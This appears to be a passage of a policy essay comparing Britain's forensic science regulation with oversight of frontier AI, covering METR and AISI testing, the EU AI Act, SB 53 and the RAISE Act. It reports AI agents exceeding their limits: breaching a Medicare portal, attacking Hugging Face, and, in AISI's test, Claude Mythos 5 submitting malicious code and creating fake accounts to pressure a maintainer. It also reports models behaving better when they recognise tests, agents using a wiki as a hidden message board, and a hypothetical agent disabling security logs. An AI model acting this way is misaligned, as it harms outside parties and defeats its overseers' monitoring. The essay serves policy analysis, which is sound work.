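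METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These protections are valuable because readers at least know that something is missing. But readers still have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence that METR itself thought could be interpreted in several ways. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since its competitors would read the report closely, but it would be more convincing if someone else decided what had to stay secret.

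In November, OpenAI announced its own arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. A delay could matter more than a redaction if a model is about to launch, because a warning published after the launch cannot affect the decision to release the model.

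Anthropic has several evaluators too, including SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but they get less access and more limited publication rights than METR. Being in both companies' programmes could help METR compare how they manage risk, if its confidentiality agreements allow this.

These evaluators may well find problems that AISI would miss, because someone who can use a company's internal tools is more likely to notice how staff handle a worrying result than someone who only tests the model. UKAS assessors can likewise examine how a laboratory produced its results. But a forensic unit that wants UKAS accreditation cannot pick another accreditation body, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and negotiate what they may see. The evaluators also cannot stop a release. They cannot replace a government accountable to Parliament, which the Commons committee thought must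 ultimately decide what risk is acceptable.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

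A pre-release test could have shown that the model was capable of such a breach, but it could not have alerted anyone when the breach happened. That requires a way to detect incidents or a duty to report them. AISI has no legal right to hear about incidents from developers, whereas the Code requires forensic units to report serious quality failures to the Regulator.

A reporting duty would make companies tell the authorities sooner after discovering an incident, but it would not help with incidents they failed to notice. The victim may not notice either. Narayan told Parliament in September that the organisations affected by a series of AI incidents over the summer had all met their countries' cybersecurity standards.

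President Trump's AI task force announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Three days later the UK government promised to look at how companies could report serious incidents and near misses. A British reporting duty might not have covered the Medicare breach, which involved an American company and an Australian system. An arrangement for institutes to share reports would help, since the same model is usually available in many countries.

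### The AISI test that reached a real project

In July 2026 AISI was itself responsible for an incident while testing the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI reported that no harm resulted.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how AISI then replayed the scenario to understand the behaviour. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. When the researchers asked separately about such an attack, the model often answered that the attack would be harmful. A test that only asked for the model's opinion could therefore have given false reassurance.

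Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The improvement may be real, or the models may behave better when they recognise a test. This limits what any evaluator can conclude from good behaviour, however much access the developer grants.

Narayan told Parliament that existing security practices and comprehensive monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the summer's incidents, including AISI's, an uncomfortable finding for a government institute whose job is to understand these risks. AISI stopped all relevant activity, investigated and published the results. With advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, it is now restricting internet access more tightly, monitoring tests as they run and isolating models and agents more securely.

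The response was open by industry standards, but AISI was investigating its own failure. In a separate published assessment, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The company had an interest in how people divided the blame between its model and AISI's test. Britain has no AI regulator that could have examined both organisations and decided whether the testing could safely restart.

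AISI also depends on Anthropic for models to test, so it has a reason to avoid embarrassing the company. It still published unflattering findings about Mythos 5, which is some evidence that this dependence did not silence it. The same incident gives developers a fair reason to ask how a tester will contain a model before they supply it without safeguards.

New legislation could still leave a gap in oversight. The Forensic Science Regulator Act largely exempts government bodies, and an AI law with the same exemption would leave AISI to investigate its own accidents.

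### Proposals for new powers

The UK government's most concrete step has been an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a wider measure to protect essential services such as hospitals and power companies. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, ministers tabled the amendment on 19 October 2026, and secondary legislation and an industry consultation are due to follow. The government presented the amendment as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them.

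In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argues that the clause would give ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems, make developers test their own models and punish those that refuse. The law could cover a developer anywhere in the world as a critical supplier if, for example, a British energy company used its model.

Smith opposes the clause, partly because ministers introduced it so late that Parliament would have little chance to examine it. That is a serious objection to a law that leaves so much to ministers. Smith also worries that regulation will delay British access to new models, and cites research by GovAI, a think tank, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK and 11% in the European Union, compared with the US. Companies were holding back models before the clause existed, so the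 British figure does not measure its effect, though stricter rules could well raise that figure.

The clause would probably not make AISI a regulator. The powers Smith describes belong to the government, and Narayan has said AISI's role in the related work on cybersecurity rules is to supply evidence and expertise. In mid-November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri still said AISI had no power to compel companies to share models.

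Others want the government to go further or be clearer about its aims. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that some peers have called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. The Commons committee wants a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, alongside targeted rules, rights for people affected by AI, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It recognised that most leading developers are American or Chinese and beyond the UK's jurisdiction. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that ministers were struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

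To make AISI less dependent on early access to models, Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to help set requirements for British companies that check AI systems, especially systems used in critical infrastructure. UKAS could then certify the companies that met them. This would give public bodies a list of approved evaluators, but developers would still decide whether to let those evaluators see an unreleased model.

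In the United States, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a more demanding system modelled on the rules for nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, would work with the Energy Department's laboratories and with defence, intelligence and health agencies to define hazard levels for AI, each with its own required safeguards. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would have six months to publish them. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as federal examiners do at large banks, and a company that hid known risks would face penalties.

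The Commons committee found that nobody in Britain has defined an unacceptable risk, and the proposal would fill that gap. Six months is ambitious, because Gary Pugh needed about two years to get the first forensic Code approved for a field with established methods. CAISSI's $10 million a year would not pay for much of the work, so the plan depends heavily on the other agencies contributing staff and money.

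## AI laws that already carry enforcement powers

The European Union and California have laws in force that bind frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. New York's law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act is by far the strongest of the three, because it lets the European Commission test a model without the developer's agreement and, in serious cases, take it off the EU market. The two state laws rely mainly on disclosure.

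| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations; penalties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Developers above both of California's thresholds |
| What they must publish | A summary of training data | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same as in California |
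| When they must report incidents | "Without undue delay" | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Can the authority demand documents? | Yes | It receives the reports that the law specifies | It receives specified reports, and a new office can write further rules |
| Can it test a model? | Yes | No | No |
| Can it stop a release on safety grounds? | Yes | No | No |
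| Largest penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| When the powers began | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | Due 1 January 2027 |

The thresholds count the arithmetic operations used to train a model, which is a rough guide to how capable it is.

### What the European Commission can do

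The AI Act applies to companies outside Europe if they offer their models there (amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). Its basic duties cover general-purpose models, which the Commission's guidance defines as models that can generate language and took more than 10^23 operations to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Its provider must then also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

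These duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Providers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and gave companies more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. The law firm Steptoe notes that the amendments did not delay the duties on general-purpose models.

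The European Commission acts through its AI Office and would normally start by asking a developer for documents and other information. If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what it can demand, including source code, the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the testers were doing. By contrast, METR has employee-like access at Anthropic only because Anthropic agreed to it.

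The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, but it must consider their ties to developers, including any contract in the previous 12 months. This could count against METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators that have agreements with developers, although they probably have the most relevant experience. A developer can object to an expert's appointment but cannot choose the expert.

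If an evaluation reveals a serious systemic risk, the Commission can order the developer to reduce it. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A formal dialogue usually comes first, according to the German trade publication KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), and the Commission can then make any promises from it binding. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act, the Commission can issue an interim order to keep a model off the market before it opens a formal case.

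Developers don't need a licence or other approval to release a model, so the Commission would have to learn of a danger in time to use its powers.

The Commission could fine a company with worldwide sales of €20 billion up to €600 million. KIberblick notes that it can also fine a developer for giving false or incomplete answers or for refusing access to a model. If the White House again asked American companies to withhold models from foreign testers, a company that complied would risk a fine for refusing the Commission but no penalty for refusing AISI.

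### The two state laws

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and must follow that framework. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The law forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers.

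The attorney general can seek a penalty if a developer breaks its own framework. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but it also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. A $1 million penalty is small for companies of this size, at about 0.2% of annual revenue even for a developer with revenue just over $500 million. A finding that a company had misled the public might hurt it more by damaging its reputation.

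The reporting duty is narrow. Loss of control over a model generally counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal might not have met either test, even if it had happened in California.

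Developers' reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the emergency services office does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. So after 11 months of the law, outsiders have little basis for judging how well reporting works.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators amended it the following year to match California's law more closely. The final law omits the original version's ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, along with its penalties of up to $30 million. But it sets a shorter deadline for incident reports than California's law does, and it creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

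### The EU code of practice

The AI Act states its duties in general terms, so independent experts wrote a code of practice to explain how companies could meet them. About 1,000 participants, including developers, contributed to the drafting. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, makes some of the Act's vaguer wording more specific. For example, signatories agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved.

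Signing the code is voluntary and does not exempt a company from the Act. A signatory can use its compliance with the code to show that it is meeting its legal duties. Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that a company that does not sign has to show that it meets those duties in another way. The Commission can also take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine.

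By August 2025 the code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No Chinese developer was on the initial list. All of these companies must still obey the Act if they offer their models in the EU.

The forensic Code has a firmer legal basis than the EU code, because Parliament approves it and it binds every unit that does the work it covers. The Commission and a board of member states judged the EU code adequate, but no legislature voted on its text. Courts can take a breach of the forensic Code into account. The AI Act has no similar provision for the EU code, and a model's release does not come before a judge.

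Developers also have considerable freedom to decide what counts as safe. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the AI Office enforces the rules using definitions that providers partly set themselves, and that nobody makes providers explain choices such as when to stop testing. Lena proposes a public classification of these choices, without telling companies what to choose.

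Forensic units also set their own targets when they validate a method, but UKAS assessors then examine their work. The EU has no equivalent routine check. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that three civil society groups complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. The signatories, who include the AI researcher Stuart Russell, want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about test results and computing power. The Commission has the legal power to verify such claims, but its evaluation unit has only about a third as many staff as AISI has technical staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

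### Enforcement so far

By early December 2026, the Commission had held its powers for four months and had not announced a fine or a formal investigation of a model developer. It had sent requests for information, the first on 24 August, three weeks after the powers began.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevented people or AI from stealing their models. The Commission also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored models after release. Separately, it questioned more than 30 companies about copyright. Some had not published the required summary of their training data, and others had ignored informal questions.

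The Commission did not send a safety request to every leading developer, because it was already talking closely with some of them. Gary Pugh, too, often tried informal requests first. The Commission's first requests were also fairly mild, since a company that ignores one gets a second and faces a fine only if it ignores that too.

In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. The Commission confirmed that the company had filed an incident report but would not disclose when the report had arrived. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before confirming it publicly, so the date could show whether the company had reported it "without undue delay". A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, warned that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

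That month the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The main weakness is that the EU took months to get access to Anthropic's model (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026). The Commission's power to demand a model had existed for less than six weeks, so the delay is mostly evidence about the older, voluntary arrangements.

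In October the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had reached the internet during tests over the summer and attacked outside organisations. OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organisations. Uuk reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

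Formal investigations could begin in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

The Act may not cover either incident, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly, but legal experts have doubted this. The exemption makes sense for harmless experiments, but it fits poorly when an experiment leads to unauthorised access to someone else's computers. If the Commission loses the argument, its powers may not cover some of the most serious incidents so far. California's duty to report on the risks of internal use would then be a useful model, despite the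 law's weak penalties.

The Commission's timing compares well with that of Pugh, who issued his first section 5 notice more than nine months after the Code took effect. Sending letters is relatively easy, but Pugh's experience with speed estimates from video suggests that deciding from the replies who poses a serious risk will take longer.

### Powers the forensic Regulator lacks, and the reverse

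Unlike the Regulator, the Commission can fine a company directly, require access to a developer's internal systems, and act against a foreign company that offers a model in the EU.

California can impose penalties too, but SB 53 gives it no power to stop dangerous work, which the Forensic Science Regulator can do by issuing a compliance notice. The Regulator can also require people to answer questions in person, while the AI Act's power to request information from model developers refers only to documents and other information.

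The Regulator and the Commission can act on a risk without first proving that anyone broke a rule. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and well-supported concern. But it must find a breach before it can impose a fine, and it needs initial evidence of one before it can issue an interim order.

The forensic system's other advantage is that UKAS does much of its checking before anyone relies on the work, whereas none of the three AI laws requires a developer to have its methods approved by an independent body before the developer releases a model.

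## Which forensic lessons carry over to an AI authority

Parliament could give an AI authority most of the Forensic Science Regulator's powers, and some that the Regulator lacks. The Regulator's powers might not work as well for AI, because the two fields differ in who can refuse bad work, what tests can establish, who the companies are and how fast the technology changes.

### Checks before a release

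A judge can keep weak forensic evidence from a jury, and fingerprint bureaux moved towards accreditation partly because they feared that prosecutors and courts would refuse their work. Nobody has a similar chance to refuse an AI model before its developer releases it, but licensing, public procurement and insurance could each provide part of that check.

Licensing comes closest. Davies and Smakman (2024), in *New rules?*, compared British regulation of medicines, finance and carbon emissions for the Ada Lovelace Institute. They found that the medicines regulator gets most of its leverage from keeping a drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective. An AI licence would likewise put the burden of proof on the company, which knows most about the model. But clinical trials take years and have agreed measures of success, such as survival rates, while nobody in Britain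 has defined an acceptable risk from AI. Licences can also favour large companies, since small drug developers often sell their discoveries to bigger ones that can afford the trials.

Requiring a licence for every capable model therefore looks premature. A waiting period would be easier to run, with the developer notifying the authority some weeks before a release and going ahead unless the authority objected. Full approval makes most sense for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies once they are released. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists weak safeguards for irreversible releases among the ten gaps it identifies.

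Government departments could also refuse to buy AI models that don't meet the authority's standards. In medicines, one body licenses a drug and another decides whether the NHS should pay for it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that public buyers require independent audits of AI developers, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence. Buyers would probably need a binding rule, since police forces often chose cheap digital forensics firms that lacked accreditation. Procurement rules would not cover models that a company uses only internally or sells only to private customers.

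An insurer might demand an audit before covering a developer. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle insurers' questions about excluding AI risks, and to require AI companies with public contracts to hold explicit cover. Insurers can price frequent losses, such as those from faulty code, but they have little data on rare catastrophes, which could cause more damage than they could pay for.

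The lack of a judge may matter less than it seems. Few lawyers had challenged evidence under the Code by December 2025, and a judge is unlikely to exclude a bad result that nobody has the knowledge and money to contest.

### Tests without known answers

A toxicology laboratory can add a known amount of cannabis to a blood sample and check whether its method finds that amount. AI testers can do something similar for abilities, for example by planting a flaw in a program and seeing whether the model finds it. Dangerous behaviour is harder to measure because testers have no true figure to compare with their result. Nobody knows how often a new model would deceive its users or escape its controls in real use. Models, unlike blood samples, can also recognise a test, as newer Claude models seem to have done when AISI replayed its July incident.

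Researchers can train a model to have a hidden fault and ask testers to find it. This is the nearest AI equivalent of a proficiency test, and an authority should require its testers to pass such exercises. But testers who find planted faults might still miss one that arose by accident.

Gary Pugh was fairly confident about regulating AI tools in forensic work. He told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that forensic scientists already validate a form of human intelligence, the comparison of fingerprints, and would approach AI in the same way. That approach is reasonable for a tool that compares fingerprints, because examiners can test it on prints from known fingers. It is less useful for a general-purpose model that people will use in ways no tester has thought of.

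An AI authority should give a model's good test result less weight than a court would give a properly validated forensic method. It should pay more attention to the developer's measures for containing and monitoring the model, which inspectors can examine directly.

### Few companies, mostly abroad

Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so an authority could know each of them well, but it might also find them hard to discipline. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) warned that a few companies could end up steering what might become central digital infrastructure. If hospitals came to depend on one company's model, an order to withdraw it could endanger patients. Members of the House of Lords had a similar worry about the forensic provider Eurofins.

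Most of the companies are also foreign. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), written jointly with academics, argued that slowing a model's release only in Britain does little for safety. This is a serious objection to copying the forensic powers, because even if a British ban kept a model out of British offices, someone abroad could still use it to attack a British hospital. The objection is weaker for faults that harm a model's own users, and a British order might alert other governments to a danger.

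### Rules that can keep up

Each version of the forensic Code took about 20 months to go from first draft to legal force. On AISI's measure, the length of the cyber tasks that the best models can complete has been doubling every five months. If an AI authority took as long to produce a code, that length would grow 16-fold in the meantime at the same rate.

The Tony Blair Institute paper recommends leaving technical details, such as thresholds and test methods, out of the Act so that expert bodies can update them. Davies and Smakman cite the Climate Change Act 2008, which created a lasting system of targets, reports and independent advice. The government later raised the 2050 target from an 80% cut in emissions to 100% without replacing the system.

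Parliament should still scrutinise rules that can halt a business. As a compromise, the authority could make an urgent rule at once, but the rule would lapse after six months unless Parliament approved it.

The authority would also need to make exceptions quickly. The forensic Regulator lets police forces apply to classify firearms outside their accreditation when a court urgently needs to decide whether to hold a suspect. Forces then send in data on how they use the allowance, according to Pugh's last annual report. An AI authority could allow urgent security fixes on similar terms.

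### The case for voluntary access

A developer that lets AISI test a model without its safeguards shows a government body the product's worst weaknesses. It may do so readily if it expects advice in return. But if the result could lead to a ban, the company's lawyers would want to approve every answer, and its engineers might stop volunteering results they did not yet understand. Those results can be the most useful, because they concern problems that nobody yet knows how to define in a rule.

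Voluntary work can also move faster, because AISI and a company can agree on a new kind of test in days, without amending a code or preparing for an appeal. Early access to unreleased models probably helps AISI recruit. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee considers the right skills essential to managing AI safety, and a legal right to access a model is of little use without people who can interpret the tests. Davies and Smakman found that regulators struggle to keep staff when industry pays more, and some researchers would be less willing to join an inspectorate than a research institute.

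The forensic record is most relevant to the argument about whether legal powers discourage candour. Referrals rose from 115 in the first year under the Act to 139 and then 183, and forensic units reported most of those 183 themselves. If the powers had frightened units into hiding mistakes, referrals should have fallen.

The legal duty to report, better detection or more mistakes could also explain the rise. Some of the referrals were general enquiries that the Regulator's staff had reclassified. Marc Bailey told the peers that units had begun to report near misses (mistakes they had caught in time) and that referrals were arriving at three to four a week by December 2025. The first total under the Act was lower than the 133 recorded in 2019–20, so the new powers could have discouraged some reports at first.

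By July 2025, no unit had received a compliance notice. The figures suggest that honest reporting can continue when a regulator uses its powers sparingly, but they don't show how units would respond to frequent punishment. AI companies may also be more guarded than forensic units, because admitting a fault could lose them customers to a competitor.

Voluntary access has failed more than once. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, MPs found in 2024 that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite an agreement at the Bletchley summit. The interruption of September 2026 showed that a foreign government could also obstruct access. A better arrangement would keep the voluntary research and set a legal minimum for access. Developers could still offer AISI more than the law required.

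### Registration, information and testing

Pugh had to run surveys to find out whom he regulated, and he still missed some police units. An AI authority could identify developers more easily, because few companies can afford the computing power to train a leading model. Listing their models would be harder, since a developer may have many internal versions. Developers should register a model when its training uses more than a set amount of computing power, then update the entry before staff start using the model and again before its release. The Tony Blair Institute paper calls computing power an imperfect guide to risk, so the authority should also be able to add a smaller model that proves unusually capable.

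The Regulator's power to demand information, which Pugh used when some informal requests failed, would suit an AI authority with few changes. The authority should be able to question the company under suspicion and also its computing suppliers, outside evaluators and customers, who may hold the only independent record of what a model did. It should not need to suspect a danger before asking for routine safety documents, because a developer may know about a problem months before outsiders have reason to suspect one.

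The AI authority would need a new power to get access to models for testing, since the Regulator has no right even to enter a laboratory. The authority should be able to have a model tested with and without its safeguards, before release and after major changes. The Tony Blair Institute paper warned that if Britain demanded too much access, other countries might do the same in ways that put companies' secrets at risk. Testing on the developer's premises would reduce that risk. Given AISI's accident in July, someone outside AISI should approve the containment before testing begins.

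### Incident reports

A duty to report incidents should transfer well, because forensic units subject to one have kept reporting their own failures. A voluntary scheme could miss many incidents. Davies and Smakman cite an estimate that about 90% of harmful drug reactions in the UK go unreported under such a scheme.

The reporting duty should cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had to ask the government in September 2026 what reporting requirements applied (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). A short first report within three days, with a fuller one later, would let the authority warn others quickly. The authority should punish concealment more heavily than the mistake. It would also need enough staff to read the reports, as the Regulator's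 backlog of referrals shows.

Companies cannot report what they have not noticed, so the authority needs other sources of information. Defence experts found important failures in forensic work, and Bailey said letters from victims of crime had produced useful leads. For AI, such sources include outside researchers, customers and employees. Former OpenAI and Anthropic staff told MPs in October that they had left over safety concerns, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Legal protection for such staff would help, as would the protection Brundage and colleagues want for researchers who test models in good faith.

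An anonymous reporting line is cheap but unlikely to be enough on its own. The Regulator's line, which the charity Crimestoppers runs, received four reports in the year to July 2025, and none raised a significant concern.

### Named executives and public declarations

Senior accountable individuals helped Pugh to find hidden forensic units. Their authority over a whole organisation mattered, because staff in some police forces offered him information only if he did not tell another unit in the same force. The role would also suit AI companies, but it needs to be stronger than it is in forensics. The named executive should be able to delay a release and should face a personal penalty for knowingly misleading the authority. In finance, senior staff must also pass a "fit and proper" test of honesty and competence.

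The declaration of compliance needs more adaptation. An opposing lawyer can question a forensic expert about their declaration in court. The public would have no such opportunity with an AI declaration, so a bare statement of compliance could reassure people too much. The developer should publish which version it tested, who did the testing, what access they had and which problems remain. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. The same rule would stop a developer from relying on an old declaration after changing the model. The authority should also check a sample of declarations, because companies would be describing their own work.

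### Orders, penalties and appeals

Forensic regulation offers little evidence on how well orders to stop work. Fifteen police organisations stopped estimating vehicle speeds after a letter from Pugh, but nobody has seen how a unit responds to a compliance notice. An AI authority should still have the power to order a company to stop, because a company with billions of dollars at stake is less likely to be persuaded by a letter.

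Orders should be narrow where possible. For example, an authority could forbid a model to act on the internet but still let people ask it questions. It should be able to set a deadline for fixing a simple breach and reserve bans for a substantial risk. It would also have to consider what users would do instead, since some police forces that stopped estimating speeds passed the work on to others. People who lost access to one AI model might switch to an open-weight model that nobody monitors.

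Bailey wanted penalties scaled to an organisation's size. Scaling matters even more in AI, where the largest companies could easily afford a fixed fine, so a penalty should be a share of worldwide revenue. The Tony Blair Institute paper expresses doubt that fines have much effect on companies' behaviour, and mentions two other possible sanctions: the loss of government contracts and the loss of access to British resources such as the health database UK Biobank. These might deter a company that wanted either, but they would also harm British patients and public services.

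The forensic appeal system is a good starting point, although no recipient of a notice has tested it. An order would stay in force unless a tribunal suspended it. A few weeks' delay can decide who leads the AI market, so the tribunal should be able to hear an urgent case within days and should include technical experts. It would also need to hear some evidence in private. Companies should be able to challenge demands for information at the tribunal, which forensic units cannot do.

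### Money and independence

The Regulator has had to negotiate with the Home Office for money to finish an investigation. An AI authority should have a multi-year budget and a reserve for investigations. A levy on developers could fund both, but Davies and Smakman heard from some experts that industry fees give companies leverage over their regulators. The danger is greater in AI because so few companies would pay. Parliament should set the levy formula in law, so that the authority never has to negotiate its income with a developer.

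Davies and Smakman also advise against giving a safety regulator a second duty to promote growth. They found that such duties in medicines and finance could compromise safety without much public benefit. This is a reasonable warning for Britain, where the government has tried to both promote AI and reduce its risks.

Staff also need rules on conflicts of interest. In the letter about Hugging Face, the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, objected that the chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency, planned to stay in post while taking a lobbying role with Anthropic. An authority could require a gap of a year or more between regulating a company and working for it.

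### Whether AISI should become the regulator

Taylor (2026) writes in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that AISI is "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. The simplest reform would be to give AISI the new powers. Its staff already know the models, and people with that knowledge are scarce. They could act on a worrying result without first persuading another body that it mattered.

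The Synlab case shows how a warning can get lost between two bodies, although UKAS and the Regulator's office now meet weekly to discuss quality reports.

Adding another body could also make AI oversight even more confused. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many regulators deal with some harms from AI but none coordinates the work. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the committee wants a new oversight body with enforcement powers, covering the whole AI supply chain. That is a much wider job than testing the most capable models, and it would be a poor fit for AISI.

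The Tony Blair Institute paper argues that AISI should test models and report publicly on compliance, while a separate body enforces the rules. In the meantime, ministers could impose penalties based on AISI's evidence. The paper compares this to health data, where the National Data Guardian gives guidance and the Information Commissioner's Office holds the enforcement powers. The main reason it gives is that companies would trust AISI less if it could punish them. Contributors included staff from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, who had an interest in a more lenient institute, though contributors did not necessarily endorse every point.

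Keeping the authority separate from AISI has advantages that do not depend on the companies' goodwill. If AISI both tested a model and banned it, it would have to defend its own test on appeal and might be slow to admit a mistake. A separate authority could also have investigated AISI's accident in July. Davies and Smakman found that several independent bodies can check one another in medicines regulation, although such bodies have sometimes had trouble coordinating in finance.

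Separation seems better, provided the law closes the gap that the Synlab case exposed. AISI should have to report a serious danger to the enforcer within a day, whether it learned of the danger through a compulsory test or voluntary research. The enforcer should have some technical staff of its own so that it can question AISI's conclusions. In its 2024 paper, the Tony Blair Institute was less sure that Britain needed a new regulator soon, but it judged that the models of the time posed limited risks. After the incidents of summer 2026, that judgment is a poor reason to wait.

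### Private auditors

Either body could leave some of the checking to private auditors. Brundage and colleagues, a group of more than 40 researchers, propose that such auditors examine whole companies, including their security and internal decisions. They describe four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. The second involves more access to confidential information and less reliance on the company's own statements, and they want the leading companies to reach it soon. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and only the fourth would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company.

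The levels are useful because accreditation has often sounded more reassuring than it was. A reader told that an audit reached only the first level would know that the auditor relied heavily on what the company provided.

The proposal includes an accreditation scheme for auditors and a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees company auditing in the United States. The non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Unlike UKAS, AI auditors would compete for work, so Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms to prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the company under audit. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the work well but could benefit if audits became compulsory.

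It may be too early for full accreditation. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit, asked experts in fields such as aerospace and nuclear safety how certification had developed. Its *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) reported that certification was consistently among the last parts of a system to mature, because it depends on settled standards. The authority could begin by approving auditors for particular tasks, such as checking a company's security, and extend the scheme as standards improve.

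### One release under two systems

Suppose Tarn, an invented American developer, plans to release a new model on 3 May 2028. One version answers questions, and an agent version can also work on a customer's computer network. The table shows how the release would proceed under voluntary access and under a law of the kind described above, with AISI testing the model and a separate authority enforcing the law.

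| Date in 2028 | Voluntary access | Statutory system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Tarn's staff start using the model. Tarn does not tell AISI. | Tarn updates the register before its staff start using the model. |
| 20 March | Tarn offers AISI the finished product for two weeks in April. | The authority requires access with and without safeguards. |
| 12 April | In 3 of 200 test runs, the agent switches off a network's security logs. | AISI finds the same fault and tells the authority that day. |
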